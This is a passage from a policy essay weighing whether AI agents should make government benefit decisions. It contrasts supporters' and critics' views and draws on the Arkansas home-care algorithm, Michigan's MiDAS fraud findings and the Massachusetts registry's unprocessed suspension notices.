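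*The Agentic State* presents agents as a way to avoid large data-cleaning projects in its chapter on internal workflows, but the next chapter calls for real-time access to government data, standard identifiers for people and places, and a trail showing where each piece of data came from and how it changed. Ilves and colleagues say this trail helps make AI decisions explainable and auditable. So an agency could start using agents without modernizing its data, but it would need a good deal of modernization to get the well-documented decisions the paper promises. The paper leaves open whether governments should adapt their old data systems or start again.

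Code for America concedes that a simpler tool is typically the better choice if it can do the job, which limits how far the argument applies. Comparing two registers or sending a reminder before a deadline doesn't need an agent.

### Could agents make government easier to scrutinize?

Caputo's main argument, which is about oversight, begins with American railways in the 19th century. They were too complicated for courts and legislatures to regulate directly, so Congress handed the work to an expert commission in 1887. Expert agencies could do more, but outsiders found it harder to judge their decisions. Courts therefore checked whether the agency had followed procedure by keeping a record, giving reasons and answering objections. Over the next century these requirements accumulated and made government slower and harder to follow. Caputo calls this the "capability-accountability trap", because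 each gain in what government could do made it harder to hold to account.

He thinks AI could break the pattern by making government easier to understand. He calls what is missing "scrutability", meaning how easily outsiders can follow an official decision and tell who is responsible for it. He expects the clearest gains in benefits and licensing, where agencies apply fairly definite criteria to huge numbers of cases.

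Agents could explain decisions more fully. The cleaner's notice could state which wages the agency counted, that they included pay from a job she reported losing in July, and that a final payslip would settle the matter, rather than just "income exceeds limit". An agent could also explain the deadline and steps for an appeal, which would help people who can't afford a lawyer.

Another advantage would be that errors are easier to correct. When one of several thousand examiners is biased, a successful appeal fixes one case and may not change how that examiner decides the next. If a single system handles all the cases, a court can order one repair that applies to every later decision. Auditors could also test the system on the same cases before and after a change. Caputo suggests that a second AI could check every decision, whereas human auditors can only check a sample.

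He compares this with how human officials actually work. An examiner who refuses a disability claim writes down her reasons, but nobody can verify that they were the real ones, and even she may not know whether they were.

Supporters sometimes overstate what an agent's log can show. A January 2026 article from the World Economic Forum describes a "glass box" with a perfect audit log of every rule followed and every action taken. A log of actions can show that the agent opened the wage file and then recommended refusal, but not why. Caputo accepts that the model's explanation may be plausible but false. He would check every fact it cites against the case record, then test whether the stated reason changes the outcome in similar cases. Code for America would split a complex task into small stages so that staff can inspect each one.

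The claim about better notices mostly holds despite this problem. If the notice gives the wrong month's wages, the cleaner can object, whether or not the explanation describes what happened inside the model. The claim that overseers will know the real reasons for decisions is much weaker, and Caputo treats such knowledge as a hope for future research.

He also acknowledges that his proposal works only if the cost of checking AI systems grows more slowly than their complexity. If the two grow together, he writes, the documentation he wants from agencies would be one more layer of paperwork.

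### How supporters explain past scandals

Automation already has a bad record in these systems, so supporters of agents need to explain why agents would be different. They can blame past failures on crude rules, bad policy and missing legal authority. Ilves and colleagues argue that rigid automation typically fails where cases vary or the rules need interpretation. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which unlawfully raised debts against welfare recipients by averaging their annual income, fits all three. An agent that could read payslips would not have needed to average recipients' income.

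Propel explains an earlier failure in a similar way. In 2015 Intuit began faxing SNAP applications for users of its tax software, TurboTax, naming itself as their authorized representative. States received applications that contained only symbols and special characters. Intuit shut the service down by 30 January. Propel thinks the idea was good and blames the failure on a lack of coordination with government.

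This reading is persuasive about causes, but it makes a weaker case for agents than their supporters hope. If bad policy caused the harm, an agency can give the same policy to an agent, which will carry it out faster. Nor can software supply missing legal authority. The argument is strongest about crude rules, but even there agents have a drawback. An expert with access to the code can find a crude rule and show it to a court, whereas an agent's tendency to misjudge one kind of case may show up only in statistics.

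### What the argument needs to be true

Ilves and colleagues describe their paper as "relatively optimistic" about reliability and leave AI safety and regulation out of its scope. They also expect many AI projects to fail as governments now run them. The World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026) likewise lists investment in the wrong places and pilots that fail to scale among the risks. The full case for letting agents decide rests on at least these premises:

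1. An agent can find the hidden dependencies in a case, such as paper queues and office habits.
2. Agencies can catch an agent's mistakes before they reach many people. One repair can fix every later case in a shared system, but one fault can also spoil every later case.
3. Officials who see only the exceptions will still notice when an agent gets ordinary cases wrong. This requires the agent to recognise which cases it should pass on.
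4. The agent does better than today's staff and software on the same cases, and the agency can show this before relying on it. A 97% accuracy target can't simply be set against SNAP's 10.62%, which is a share of money and not of decisions. At 97%, an agent would still get 30,000 of every million claims wrong.
5. The record is good enough for a person to contest a decision, and someone has the duty and the power to put it right.
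6. A simpler tool would not bring most of the same benefit.

Code for America's version of the argument depends less on these premises. If an agent only sorts the cleaner's documents and a caseworker decides, a misread payslip can still mislead the caseworker, but it can't by itself stop the cleaner's rent money.

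## The case against letting agents decide, and the case for repairing systems first

Lawyers who represent people on benefits doubt most of those premises, because they have fought earlier automation in court. Kevin De Liban, who founded the advocacy group TechTonic Justice, argues that agencies use automation on people who are badly placed to contest it, and that they adopt systems their own staff can't explain. Other critics, including Code for America founder Jennifer Pahlka and writers at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, are friendlier to AI. But they think governments are bad at buying, understanding and changing their own systems, and they expect little from agents until that improves.

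### How an algorithm came to set home-care hours in Arkansas

One case strongly influenced De Liban's view. Through Medicaid, Arkansas pays carers to visit elderly and disabled people so that they can stay out of nursing homes. Until 2013 a nurse visited each applicant, asked about 30 questions and decided how many hours of care to give, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a fact sheet for recipients. The state then brought in a questionnaire with more than 280 questions, but nurses still set the hours. In January 2016 the state handed that decision to software, though nurses still asked the questions.

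The software used about 60 of the answers to sort people into 23 groups, through a kind of flowchart, and everyone in a group got the same number of hours. It didn't estimate how long it takes to bathe or feed someone. Lecher (2018), in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, reports that scoring three instead of four on one of a handful of items could reduce some people's care by dozens of hours a month. InterRAI, a nonprofit coalition of health researchers, had designed the sorting method, but Arkansas chose how many hours went with each group. The state later admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind those numbers.

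Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had been getting 56 hours of care a week. In 2016 an assessor typed in her answers and told her she would get 32, although her condition hadn't improved. A state review that May found that 47% of recipients, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. Officials said many others had gained hours, but didn't say how large the gains or losses were.

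The people with the greatest needs may have lost the most. About 100 people came to Legal Aid within a year, and most had been getting at least 40 hours of care a week and had lost between 20% and 60% of it. People who call a lawyer aren't a representative sample, but by November 2016 only 158 of the about 8,000 people in the programme were in the group that got 46 hours. The Arkansas Supreme Court later wrote that recipients "have gone without bathing, have missed treatments and turnings", according to The Guardian's *What happened when a ‘wildly irrational’ algorithm made crucial healthcare decisions* (2021).

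### What the lawsuits uncovered

Nurses who couldn't explain the cuts told recipients that the computer had made the decision. De Liban, then a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, learned of the algorithm only after suing the state in federal court in 2016.

Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor behind the algorithm, explained it in court. De Liban asked him to use the assessment of one plaintiff, Ethel Jacobs, to sort her into a group himself. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation and promised to restore her hours.

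The mistake came from the contractor that ran the software. It had installed a version that ignored diabetes and had coded cerebral palsy wrongly, and the coding mistake gave hundreds of people the wrong hours, mostly too few. The contractor's president accepted blame for the cerebral palsy mistake but said the company had believed it was using the right version. Fries didn't consider the diabetes omission an error either, and New York uses the same version. But he estimated that the omission had hurt about 19% of recipients, which would be roughly 1,500 people.

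Craig Cloud, who ran the state's services for older adults, and senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in their department who could explain it. Yet it was easy to explain by the standards of AI. It is a flowchart that fits on about 20 printed pages, and its designer could work through a case during a court hearing. An agency that can't explain such an algorithm would have more trouble explaining an AI agent's decisions.

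Some of De Liban's other complaints are harder to settle. He found that an assessor had recorded a person as having no foot problems because the person was an amputee. That fault lies as much in the form or the assessor as in the software. He also says that catching pneumonia could reduce someone's hours, but Fries denies this.

Appeals did little to expose the errors. At one point before the federal ruling, 196 people had appealed and nine had won, most of them Legal Aid clients who made procedural arguments. A recipient could hardly show that the software had miscoded her illness when the department didn't know it had. In internal emails, officials nevertheless discussed whether people who hadn't appealed had given up their right to the missing care. One eventually wrote that compensating them felt like the right thing to do.

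### What the courts ordered

Legal Aid won the federal case in November 2016. The state improved its notices to list the answers that had changed since the previous assessment, then resumed using the algorithm. Dobbs got her hours back for a while and then lost them again.

Seven recipients sued in state court in January 2017. They argued that the department had not told the public enough about the algorithm when it adopted the rule behind it, and said their hours of care had fallen by 43% on average. The court temporarily stopped the department from cutting their care, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. In May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the department from using the algorithm for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. The department's *Court Ordered Information*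 says this was because the original notice did not describe how significant the change was.

The department replaced the algorithm with a different method in January 2019, although The Guardian wrote that the algorithm was "finally thrown out" in 2018. Before that, the department had adopted an emergency rule to keep using the algorithm. Griffen suspended that rule and held the department in contempt, a finding that the state's Supreme Court overturned in 2019 by five votes to two, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Meanwhile, the department held five public hearings and adopted a permanent rule, and in October 2018 Griffen allowed it to use the algorithm again. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Agencies late to get Medicaid proposals* describes the plan for the new method, which estimates how many minutes of help a person needs with tasks such as dressing and bathing.

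Griffen's ruling was therefore about public notice, and it did not settle whether the hours were right or whether software should set them at all. The ban also left a backlog of almost 2,400 people waiting for a decision on their applications and more than 2,800 overdue for an annual assessment. The department said it had no way to assess people under the ban. De Liban thought the department could simply have let nurses set the hours again.

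### How far the advocates' objection reaches

De Liban argues in *AI Means ‘Oh No’ for Low-Income Americans* that a careless or biased caseworker can harm a few hundred people at most, while a coding error can reach everyone whose case goes through the software. People often don't know that software is involved, or how it works, so they can't show that it was wrong. He also says AI gives policy choices, such as benefit cuts, a "cloak of rationality".

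Arkansas illustrates the last point. Fries told The Guardian that his method divides up whatever care a state is willing to pay for, and doesn't calculate how much people need. Correct code would still have left many people with less care, because the state had decided how many hours each group would get. Officials defended the algorithm as more objective than nurses, who they said could show favouritism. Recipients replied that the state had no evidence of this.

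De Liban also thinks the usual ways of holding agencies to account fail people on low incomes. They can't afford lawyers, and legal aid can't take every case. Governors rarely suffer politically when benefits systems fail, and contractors whose systems fail keep winning work. Idaho, which also used a formula to set home-care budgets, refused to disclose it, calling it a trade secret. According to the lawyer who led the challenge there, officials hearing appeals said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the result. JURIST's *UK use of AI in digital welfare system sparks human rights concerns* reports a related complaint from Amnesty International, which says Britain's digital benefits systems exclude disabled people.

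De Liban made a broad objection in KALW's *TechTonic Justice's Kevin De Liban discusses how AI can cause problems* (2025), saying he had not seen any government use of AI where the public wasn't likely to be harmed. The narrower objection he made to Axios in 2026 is much easier to defend. He said officials should either vet these technologies properly or use a lower-tech method.

Software that can only approve people is a good test of the broad form. When states resumed Medicaid eligibility checks in 2023, a six-person team from the US Digital Service, then a federal technology unit, helped them fix automatic renewals. For these renewals, software checks data the state already holds and extends a person's coverage without asking for a form. Luke Farrell, who worked on the team, reports in *Lessons from Pandemic Medicaid Automation for Work Requirements* that automatic renewals rose by 21.6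 percentage points and denials over paperwork fell by 8.3 points in the four states he and his colleagues studied, relative to other states. Farrell was evaluating his own team's work, but the estimates were peer reviewed and the effect is large.

This was ordinary software and not AI, as De Liban could point out, but so was the Arkansas algorithm. TechTonic Justice's *Inescapable AI* also defines AI broadly, and under its definition 73 million low-income people are exposed to AI-related decisions in Medicaid, partly through eligibility and enrolment. That figure may well include people whose coverage such software renewed, because it counts everyone exposed and not only those harmed.

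De Liban's reasons also carry less weight when software can only approve. A coding error can still affect thousands of people, but it doesn't cut off their care, and few people need to contest an approval. For this to hold, staff have to decide the remaining cases promptly, without counting the lack of an automatic approval against anyone, and the agency shouldn't later demand repayment for its own wrong approvals. If an agent couldn't read the cleaner's payslip, for example, a caseworker would have to look at it before anyone stopped her rent money.

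Tools that claimants or their lawyers control fall outside most of the argument, which is about what governments, employers and landlords do to people. LawSites' *Legal Aid Organizations Embrace AI at Twice the Rate of Other Lawyers* (2025) reports a survey in which 74% of legal aid organizations were using AI and 88% of respondents thought it could help narrow the gap in access to justice. Everlaw, which ran the survey, sells legal software, so the enthusiasm may be somewhat overstated. Tools meant to help can also cause harm, and TechTonic Justice counts machine translation in benefits offices among the causes of delays and denied benefits.

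So the objection is strongest when software takes an adverse action, or in practice determines it, and nobody at the agency can explain it. This applies to level 5 agents, and to level 3 agents if officials routinely adopt their recommendations. The objection gives little reason to oppose an agent that finds a missing document or renews someone's coverage.

### Why others would start with the agency itself

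The Arkansas failure can also be blamed on the state's lack of expertise, because a contractor made the coding mistake and the state employed nobody who could catch it. Pahlka and the Niskanen writers see this lack as the main problem, whether or not an agency uses AI. They call what is missing "state capacity", meaning a government's ability to achieve its policy goals.

Pahlka saw the problem in the summer of 2020, when she worked on California's backlog of unemployment claims. In *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (Pahlka, 2024), she recalls remarking to a colleague that only a handful of the department's 5,000 people understood its computer systems. The colleague corrected her, saying that a handful understood individual pieces but nobody understood how the pieces worked together. Many people did understand the request for proposals for a replacement system, which the department had been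 working on for eleven years.

The rules can be as complicated as the software. New Jersey's labour commissioner once brought boxes holding 7,119 pages of active unemployment regulations to a legislative hearing to show why his department couldn't process claims faster, Pahlka told Fortune (2025). Pahlka thinks AI could make it much easier to sort through and redraft such rules. But she says in ChinaTalk's *Jen Pahlka* that AI can't get the new rules enacted, because that takes political will and some people benefit from the existing ones.

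Adding AI to these systems may produce "faster inefficiency", as Lewis (2026) calls it in *AI in government*, an essay for Niskanen. Her example is the federal government's retirement paperwork, which the Office of Personnel Management stores underground in Boyers, Pennsylvania. AI could extract the data from a scanned file in seconds, but a retiree's wait will hardly change if an employee first has to fetch the paper.

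Lewis also thinks *The Agentic State* expects too much too soon. Models have improved a great deal since she wrote in January 2026, which weakens the parts of her case that depend on what AI can't yet do. But she is still right that even a very capable agent can act only where security rules, other agencies and the law give it access.

### The vendor trap

Lewis uses the term "vendor trap" for a pattern from earlier rounds of modernization. An agency pays a contractor to update an old system, and the contractor moves it onto newer technology that is itself decades old. The contractor sells the work under a fashionable label, which used to be "mobile" or "cloud" and is now "AI", but the agency still has much the same system. Some vendors now market updated rules engines as "AI-ready".

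Funding rules make it hard for states to leave their existing contractors. Menchaca and Mansell (2025), in *Don't let work requirements become the next expensive government tech meltdown*, describe how this works in Medicaid. The federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) repays states 90% of the cost of designing and building their systems and 75% of the cost of running them. In return, a state has to submit a detailed plan before work starts and go back for approval if it changes its approach. Approval took 43 days on average in 2024. A state with a deadline from Congress will often extend its existing contract instead of looking for a better supplier. The contractor then has little reason to lower its price, and the state may have nobody who can tell whether the price is fair.

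In 2023 Georgia had 35 requests for changes to its eligibility system, which were projected to take more than 104,000 hours of work, an average of nearly 3,000 hours each. Deloitte alone has eligibility contracts in 25 states, worth at least $6 billion, according to a KFF investigation quoted in LPE Project's *The Means Testing Industrial Complex*.

Legal advocates agree with much of this. In the National Health Law Program's *New NHeLP Map Reveals the Private Companies Profiting from State Medicaid Eligibility*, lawyer Shandra Hartly describes how vendors build flawed systems, people lose coverage, and states pay the same vendors again for repairs. TechTonic Justice helped with the project, which publishes the vendors' contracts.

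An agent could easily add to the same problem. Suppose a state adds a renewal agent to its existing contract, and the agent starts misreading payslips from one large employer. If only the contractor can see the agent's instructions and logs, state staff may not be able to find the cause. They would have to file a change request and wait for the contractor, while more of that employer's workers came up for renewal.

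### What to repair first, and what waiting costs

Pahlka told Fortune that her priorities are to make it easier to hire the right people and fire the wrong ones, cut procedure, invest in digital and data infrastructure, and bring the people who write policy closer to those who carry it out. Lewis recommends that agencies define the problem before they choose a tool, and put policy, legal and technical staff on one team. She would try AI first on lower-risk work such as cleaning data, searching documents and tracking the status of cases.

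Menchaca and Mansell's more specific proposal for Medicaid's new work requirements might remove the need for an agent in many cases. States have to check that people work 80 hours a month, but people also meet the requirement if they earn at least $580 a month, which is 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage. Menchaca and Mansell want CMS to let states confirm this income from the quarterly wage files that employers already submit. Quarterly totals can mislead, as they did in the cleaner's case, but they do little harm if a state uses them only to confirm that someone qualifies and asks the person when the total falls short.

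Supporters of agents object that repairing systems first takes so long that people go on losing benefits in the meantime. California's procurement had lasted eleven years without producing a new system, and GAO found federal modernization slow too. Wisconsin's eligibility system for Medicaid and food assistance dates from 1994, according to KFF Health News' *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law*. Pahlka accepts that standing still also has risks, and she wrote an endorsement for *The Agentic State*, so she is not asking governments to wait until everything works.

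Farrell's team had a better answer, which was to repair old systems without replacing them. The team went through each state's renewal rules as programmers had coded them. It found one calculation that multiplied quarterly income by 12 to get annual income, which tripled people's apparent income. Some states' software also judged the household as a whole, so children lost coverage when their parents didn't qualify. Farrell says in Complex Systems' *Understanding government procurement, with Luke Farrell* that over 500,000 children had lost Medicaid because of badly designed software. The team usually had fixes ready within four to six weeks, and Hawaii made one of its changes in two weeks. In just under a year, the team worked in eight states that together had over 40% of the country's Medicaid enrollees.

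That makes a strong case for small repairs, but it has limits. Renewal is a single process, and these states already held the data they needed. A team like this couldn't replace a mainframe in six weeks. The federal unit behind the team no longer exists in that form, and Farrell and many of his colleagues have resigned. States would have to hire such people themselves, and stricter Medicaid rules are due in 2027.

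Pahlka and Cass Madison, who runs the Center for Civic Futures, a nonprofit that funds benefits technology, hope AI will make up some of the difference. In StateScoop's *States have a chance to finally fix their benefits systems*, they argue that a small state team with AI tools could draft and test changes to live systems in days instead of months. Their organizations are offering up to $10 million for such projects, which is very little compared with the states' existing contracts. They also admit that some states have no access to the code they paid for. Those states would have to renegotiate their contracts before they could use AI coding tools on it.

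The two groups of critics disagree most about safeguards. Pahlka fears that cautious officials will turn sensible requirements into barriers. She cites a GAO finding that federal rulemaking with public comment takes four years on average, by which time any AI system under review would be out of date. But De Liban's clients won in state court because Arkansas had not properly followed that kind of process. When the department later did so, with five hearings, it took less than five months. A state rule on one algorithm is simpler than most federal rules, but the example suggests that public notice needn't take years.

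### Five questions that divide the three views

Supporters of agents, legal advocates and those who would repair systems first disagree on five questions that evidence can help to answer:

1. What can an agent see? Ilves and colleagues expect agents to read the letters and mismatched records that defeat a rules engine. Pahlka's experience in California suggests a difficulty: if no employee knows how the parts of a system fit together, nobody can tell the agent what it is missing. De Liban would add that a score on a form leaves out much of what a nurse notices in someone's home.
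2. How far do errors spread before someone stops them? Caputo likes shared systems because one repair fixes every later case. De Liban worries about the thousands of people who are harmed before the repair. Farrell's team fixed errors in weeks, but some of the faulty code had been there for years.
3. Does human review work? Supporters want officials to concentrate on the exceptions. In Arkansas, reviewers upheld nearly every cut while the software was miscounting. Lewis wants continuing human oversight, and Pahlka doubts that sign-offs help when the people signing don't understand the system.
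4. Can an agency show that an agent is reliable before depending on it? Ilves and colleagues propose accuracy targets. Arkansas hadn't even projected how large its cuts would be, which is the sort of failure De Liban has in mind when he tells officials to vet a system or not use it. Lewis would begin with pilots where mistakes cost little.
5. Who answers for a wrong decision? Caputo thinks AI could make responsibility easier to trace. In Arkansas the nurses blamed the computer, the department's software came from a contractor, and the contractor thought it was using the right version. Pahlka and the Niskanen writers would have the agency employ people who understand the system well enough to answer for it themselves.

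## Can an agent see everything a decision depends on?

An agent works from the records it can reach, but in an old agency some of what matters is in a scanner's archive, an unopened queue or a box in a storeroom. Failures in two American states show the risk. Michigan's unemployment software accused thousands of people of fraud, sometimes without using evidence they had already sent in. The Massachusetts motor vehicle registry let drivers keep licences they should have lost, because notices about those drivers were never added to their records. Neither case involved an AI agent, but both agencies had recently replaced systems about thirty years old.

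### How Michigan moved its unemployment records

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency ran on a 30-year-old mainframe programmed in COBOL. According to *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018), the agency wanted a replacement that would pay only people who qualified, handle claims faster, and save money by letting it cut more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff. It spent $44.4 million and 26 months on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which went live on 1 October 2013. The agency declared the project a success, on time and under budget. The number of people suspected of fraud soon rose to about five times the old average.

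Some old records were lost in the move to MiDAS. *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a Detroit Free Press account carried by Government Technology, draws on internal documents and appeal decisions that the newspaper obtained. These suggest that some data never reached MiDAS, and that some disappeared so completely that even the old system could not reproduce it. In May 2014 CSG, a consultant to the agency, wrote that source documents for cases converted from the old system were "often no longer available". By September, old cases made up a third of the agency's workload. Officials would neither confirm nor deny a conversion problem, so the number of lost records is unknown.

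MiDAS could also miss new documents, because forms that claimants faxed went into FileNet, a separate document archive it could not read. One man from Marquette faxed his form to the agency and still got a fraud finding. The judge who reversed the finding in January 2015 explained that the information had been in FileNet but "was never processed".

### How silence became fraud

Under Michigan law, a claimant commits fraud only if they were overpaid because of an intentional and material false statement or omission. In a later lawsuit over MiDAS, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how the software concluded that claimants had committed fraud (*Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*).

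MiDAS first compared benefit payments with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer did not break the wages down by week, the software divided the total equally among the quarter's 13 weeks. Suppose a man earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses his job and claims benefits for the other eight. The formula assigns him $500 for each week, so he appears to have worked throughout his claim.

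A discrepancy triggered a questionnaire, which asked whether the person had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. People who had chosen paperless contact got a generic email telling them to check their online account, with no mention of fraud. Others got a letter at their last known address. MiDAS looked back as far as six years, so it sent questionnaires to many people who had stopped claiming and had little reason to check their accounts. When letters came back undeliverable, the agency did not update the file, and MiDAS kept sending mail to the same address.

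People had 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper. If no reply reached the system in time, its logic tree, a fixed series of if-then rules, recorded intentional fraud. It recorded the same finding for anyone who ticked "I needed the money" as a reason, even if they had denied giving false information. The system usually made these decisions at night, then sent out notices demanding repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the sum. If the person didn't pay, it tried to collect the money from their tax refunds and wages.

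CSG had recommended the automation partly because staff were reluctant to find fraud, which they considered too punitive. The old process may have depended on staff hesitating before they called a claimant a fraudster, but no specification for the new system would have listed that hesitation as a function to preserve.

Silence is poor evidence of fraud when many honest people never see the question. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 of 1,000 flagged claimants committed fraud, and that 80% of the guilty and half of the innocent don't reply. A rule that treats silence as fraud would then accuse 80 guilty and 450 innocent people, so about 85% of those accused would be innocent. Michigan's actual error rate was at least as high.

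### What the 93% figure measures

In its first re-review, the state checked 22,427 automated fraud findings and found 20,965 of them wrong, a 93% error rate that Michigan Public's *State review* reported in December 2016. Charette reports that a later, fuller review counted 40,195 cases that the algorithm had decided alone and found 85% of them wrong. Findings with some human involvement had a lower error rate but were still often wrong.

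In the court record, the agency estimated that only about 14.8% of its fraud findings from the period might have been automated. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier figures, and the state's own list of people with MiDAS fraud cases had 67,740 names. The discrepancy probably comes from different definitions of "automated", since a worker could open a case by hand and leave the software to decide it. In one plaintiff's case, an employee typed in his old handwritten answers, and about four hours later an entry marked "batch" showed the software closing the case.

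The silence rule was probably the largest cause of the 93% figure, with lost records and unreadable faxes making it worse. Federal reviewers found that most of the intentional fraud cases they examined had come from unreturned questionnaires, and state examiners later overturned every finding that rested on silence alone. The figure is therefore not a measure of lost data. Some of these people may also have been overpaid through an honest mistake, which the law treats differently from fraud, so the figure does not show that 93% had received the right amount.

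### What judges could see in 2014

Appeal judges noticed the missing evidence early. On 29 April 2014, one threw out a fraud finding against a landscaping worker and blamed a "glitch" in MiDAS. The man had told the agency that he quit his job in August 2013, and it had refused him benefits for that reason. The fraud finding was that he had hidden this fact, so MiDAS almost certainly did not have his report. In July, another judge wrote that a fraud notice had gone out because MiDAS could not read the fact-finding information.

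Missing records also led to overpayments. One claimant failed to register for work when he opened a new claim in October 2013, and the system did not detect this. The agency paid him until February 2014, then accused him of fraud and demanded the money back with penalties. The judge called its evidence "laughable", since failing to register does not improve anyone's chance of getting benefits.

Unlike MiDAS, these judges could hear from the claimant, who could bring a copy of the missing form. The agency was a party to every appeal and had CSG's warnings about converted cases, yet automated fraud findings continued until August 2015, more than 15 months after the April decision. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* reports that judges fully upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed.

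### The notices nobody read in Massachusetts

In May 2019 police in Connecticut arrested a Massachusetts truck driver on suspicion of driving under the influence. He refused a chemical test, which disqualified him from driving commercially. Connecticut notified the Massachusetts registry electronically on 29 May and on paper, but the registry acted on neither notice. On 21 June the man's pickup truck and trailer collided with a group of motorcycles in New Hampshire, and seven people died. According to CommonWealth Beacon, the registry later acknowledged that he would have lost his commercial licence if it had processed either notice before the crash, though that might not have kept him off the road.

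The electronic notice reached ATLAS, the registry's new computer system, whose driver licensing part had gone live in March 2018. This account comes from *Preliminary Review of State-to-State Communications and Actions Underway* (2019) by Breen, the state transport department's general counsel, and Tesler, who had just taken over the registry. Connecticut's suspension was due to start on 10 June, and ATLAS, as programmed, could not process a suspension with a future date, so it put the notice in a queue for staff to deal with by hand. The queue held 365 notices of serious offences, and nobody appeared to have the job of reading them.

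When staff finally went through the queue, they found that 362 of the 365 notices duplicated matters the registry had already handled. Of the other three, only the truck driver's called for an automatic suspension. Anyone sampling the queue would almost certainly have concluded that it was harmless.

One employee opened the notice for seven seconds on the day it arrived. The Associated Press, citing a preliminary audit, reported that he had no training in adding convictions to a record. His unit mainly worked through a list of about 40,000 possible duplicate licences, and ATLAS mixed the suspension notices among them in no particular order. A year before the crash, a consultant had warned managers that it was unclear who was responsible for the items in ATLAS's queues. But the consultant provisionally listed this queue among the "interesting counts" that did not necessarily need action. These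 details come from the Massachusetts Legislature's *Final Report of the Joint Committee on Transportation* (2021).

Paper notices had been accumulating for much longer. From about March 2018, staff sorted notices from other states into bins by month and stored them unread. Searchers found 58 containers at headquarters, and processing the notices inside led to 940 suspensions for 746 drivers, according to Breen and Tesler's *Review of State-to-State Communications and Actions Underway* (2019). They also recovered 72 boxes from an archive, with some notices dating from 2011.

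Former registrar Erin Deveney told the Massachusetts Legislature that she had prioritised in-state violations because national databases already covered out-of-state ones, at least in part. But the registry checked the National Driver Register for ordinary licences only when someone applied or renewed, and renewals came every five years. A driver suspended elsewhere just after renewing could keep a clean record in Massachusetts for most of the next five years.

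Rhode Island relied on the same register to notify Massachusetts. In October 2019 Tesler reported that Rhode Island planned to send 22,500 notices, dating back to 2017, that Massachusetts had never received. Rhode Island replied that it had entered them all in the national system, so the paper copies were duplicates. Each state could point to an existing record, but that did not add the information to a Massachusetts driver's file.

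### Was the new software to blame?

WBUR (2019) reported that Grant Thornton, the firm hired to audit the registry, described breakdowns in several departments at once. In its final report, the firm faulted a long-standing policy of giving out-of-state notices low priority, inattention to ATLAS's operational reports, and the lack of a working compliance function, according to CommonWealth Beacon.

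The Joint Committee on Transportation thought the audit had barely examined the design and testing of ATLAS. It also questioned the auditors' independence, because their project lead had written that the recommendations needed to be "aligned" with the registry's current approach. The committee found emails showing that nobody had tested ATLAS's interstate messaging from end to end before launch. After the crash, the vendor, FAST, had to investigate before it could explain why its own software had set the notice aside.

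There is little evidence that FAST, which had also designed MiDAS, was to blame for both failures. The paper backlog in Massachusetts was years older than ATLAS, and the registry itself left the notices in bins. The committee even doubts that better handling of paper would have caught the truck driver's suspension, since staff may have been barred from entering it because of concern about duplicate entries. ATLAS did, however, add a new way of losing notices at an agency that already ignored many of them.

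### When nothing on file counts as a fact

Both states treated a gap in an agency's records as a fact about a person. Michigan concluded that a claimant had lied because it had no reply on file, and Massachusetts treated a driver as fit to drive because it had no suspension on file. The accurate entry in both cases would have been "unknown".

Michigan and Massachusetts had opposite defaults for missing information, and so caused opposite kinds of harm. Michigan's software took money from claimants when evidence was missing, while the Massachusetts registry left a licence in force. A general rule of doing nothing when in doubt would have spared Michigan's claimants, but Massachusetts was already doing roughly that, and harm still resulted. An agency has to choose the default for each kind of decision according to who gets hurt if a record is missing.

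### What an agent might do with an empty search

The cleaner's former employer has faxed a letter saying when her job ended, and an agent searches her file for it. The search returns no results. This could have several causes, and the agent sees the same empty list for all of them.

| Why the search finds nothing | Example | A check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The document doesn't exist | The employer never wrote | Ask the employer and the claimant |
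| It is in another store | Faxes in Michigan's FileNet | Consult a list of every place the agency keeps documents |
| It is waiting in a queue | Connecticut's notice in ATLAS | Look at the queue's size and its oldest item |
| It disappeared in a data move | Michigan records from before October 2013 | Compare monthly totals in the old and new systems |
| It is under another name or number | A letter using the cleaner's maiden name | Search again by birth date and address |
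| The search itself failed | The agent's access has expired | Search for a document known to exist |

An agent that skips these checks might write "no evidence that the employment ended" in its summary. To the caseworker, this looks like a finding about the cleaner, but it only means that one search of one database returned nothing. If the agent also drafts the refusal, the notice will repeat the mistake.

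An agent could also do much better than MiDAS did. The cleaner's form may include the note "letter to follow from employer", which a logic tree would ignore. An agent can infer that the letter probably exists, look for it elsewhere, and ask her for a copy. It can also notice that no faxes have reached any claimant's file since Tuesday, which suggests a broken scanner rather than uncooperative employers.

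The agency has to give the agent tools that show what it might have missed. A search tool should report which stores it covered, how recent their contents are and whether any part of the search failed. The agent also needs a way to record "unknown" and the authority to hold an adverse action while it asks for missing information. Speed targets can discourage this, because a target of settling nearly every case within ten days gives the agent a reason to treat an empty search as an answer.

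Asking people for information isn't enough by itself. Michigan did that, but one plaintiff in the MiDAS lawsuit never answered a questionnaire sent to her old address, and a later letter to that address came back undelivered. In December 2014 she told the agency that she was living in a homeless shelter. The agency never sent the questionnaire again, but in January it sent a fraud finding to the shelter. It had the returned letter and the new address on file and only needed to connect them. Language models are good at connecting facts like these, if someone tells them that a person who doesn't answer a question may not have received it.

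If an agent queries every gap, claimants get more paperwork and their replies create a new queue for someone to read. The 365 notices in Massachusetts show how easily one urgent item gets lost among hundreds of harmless ones. It makes more sense for the agent to ask only when the answer could change the decision, and to prioritise cases where a mistake would stop someone's income or leave a dangerous driver on the road.

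### Can AI find the dependencies nobody wrote down?

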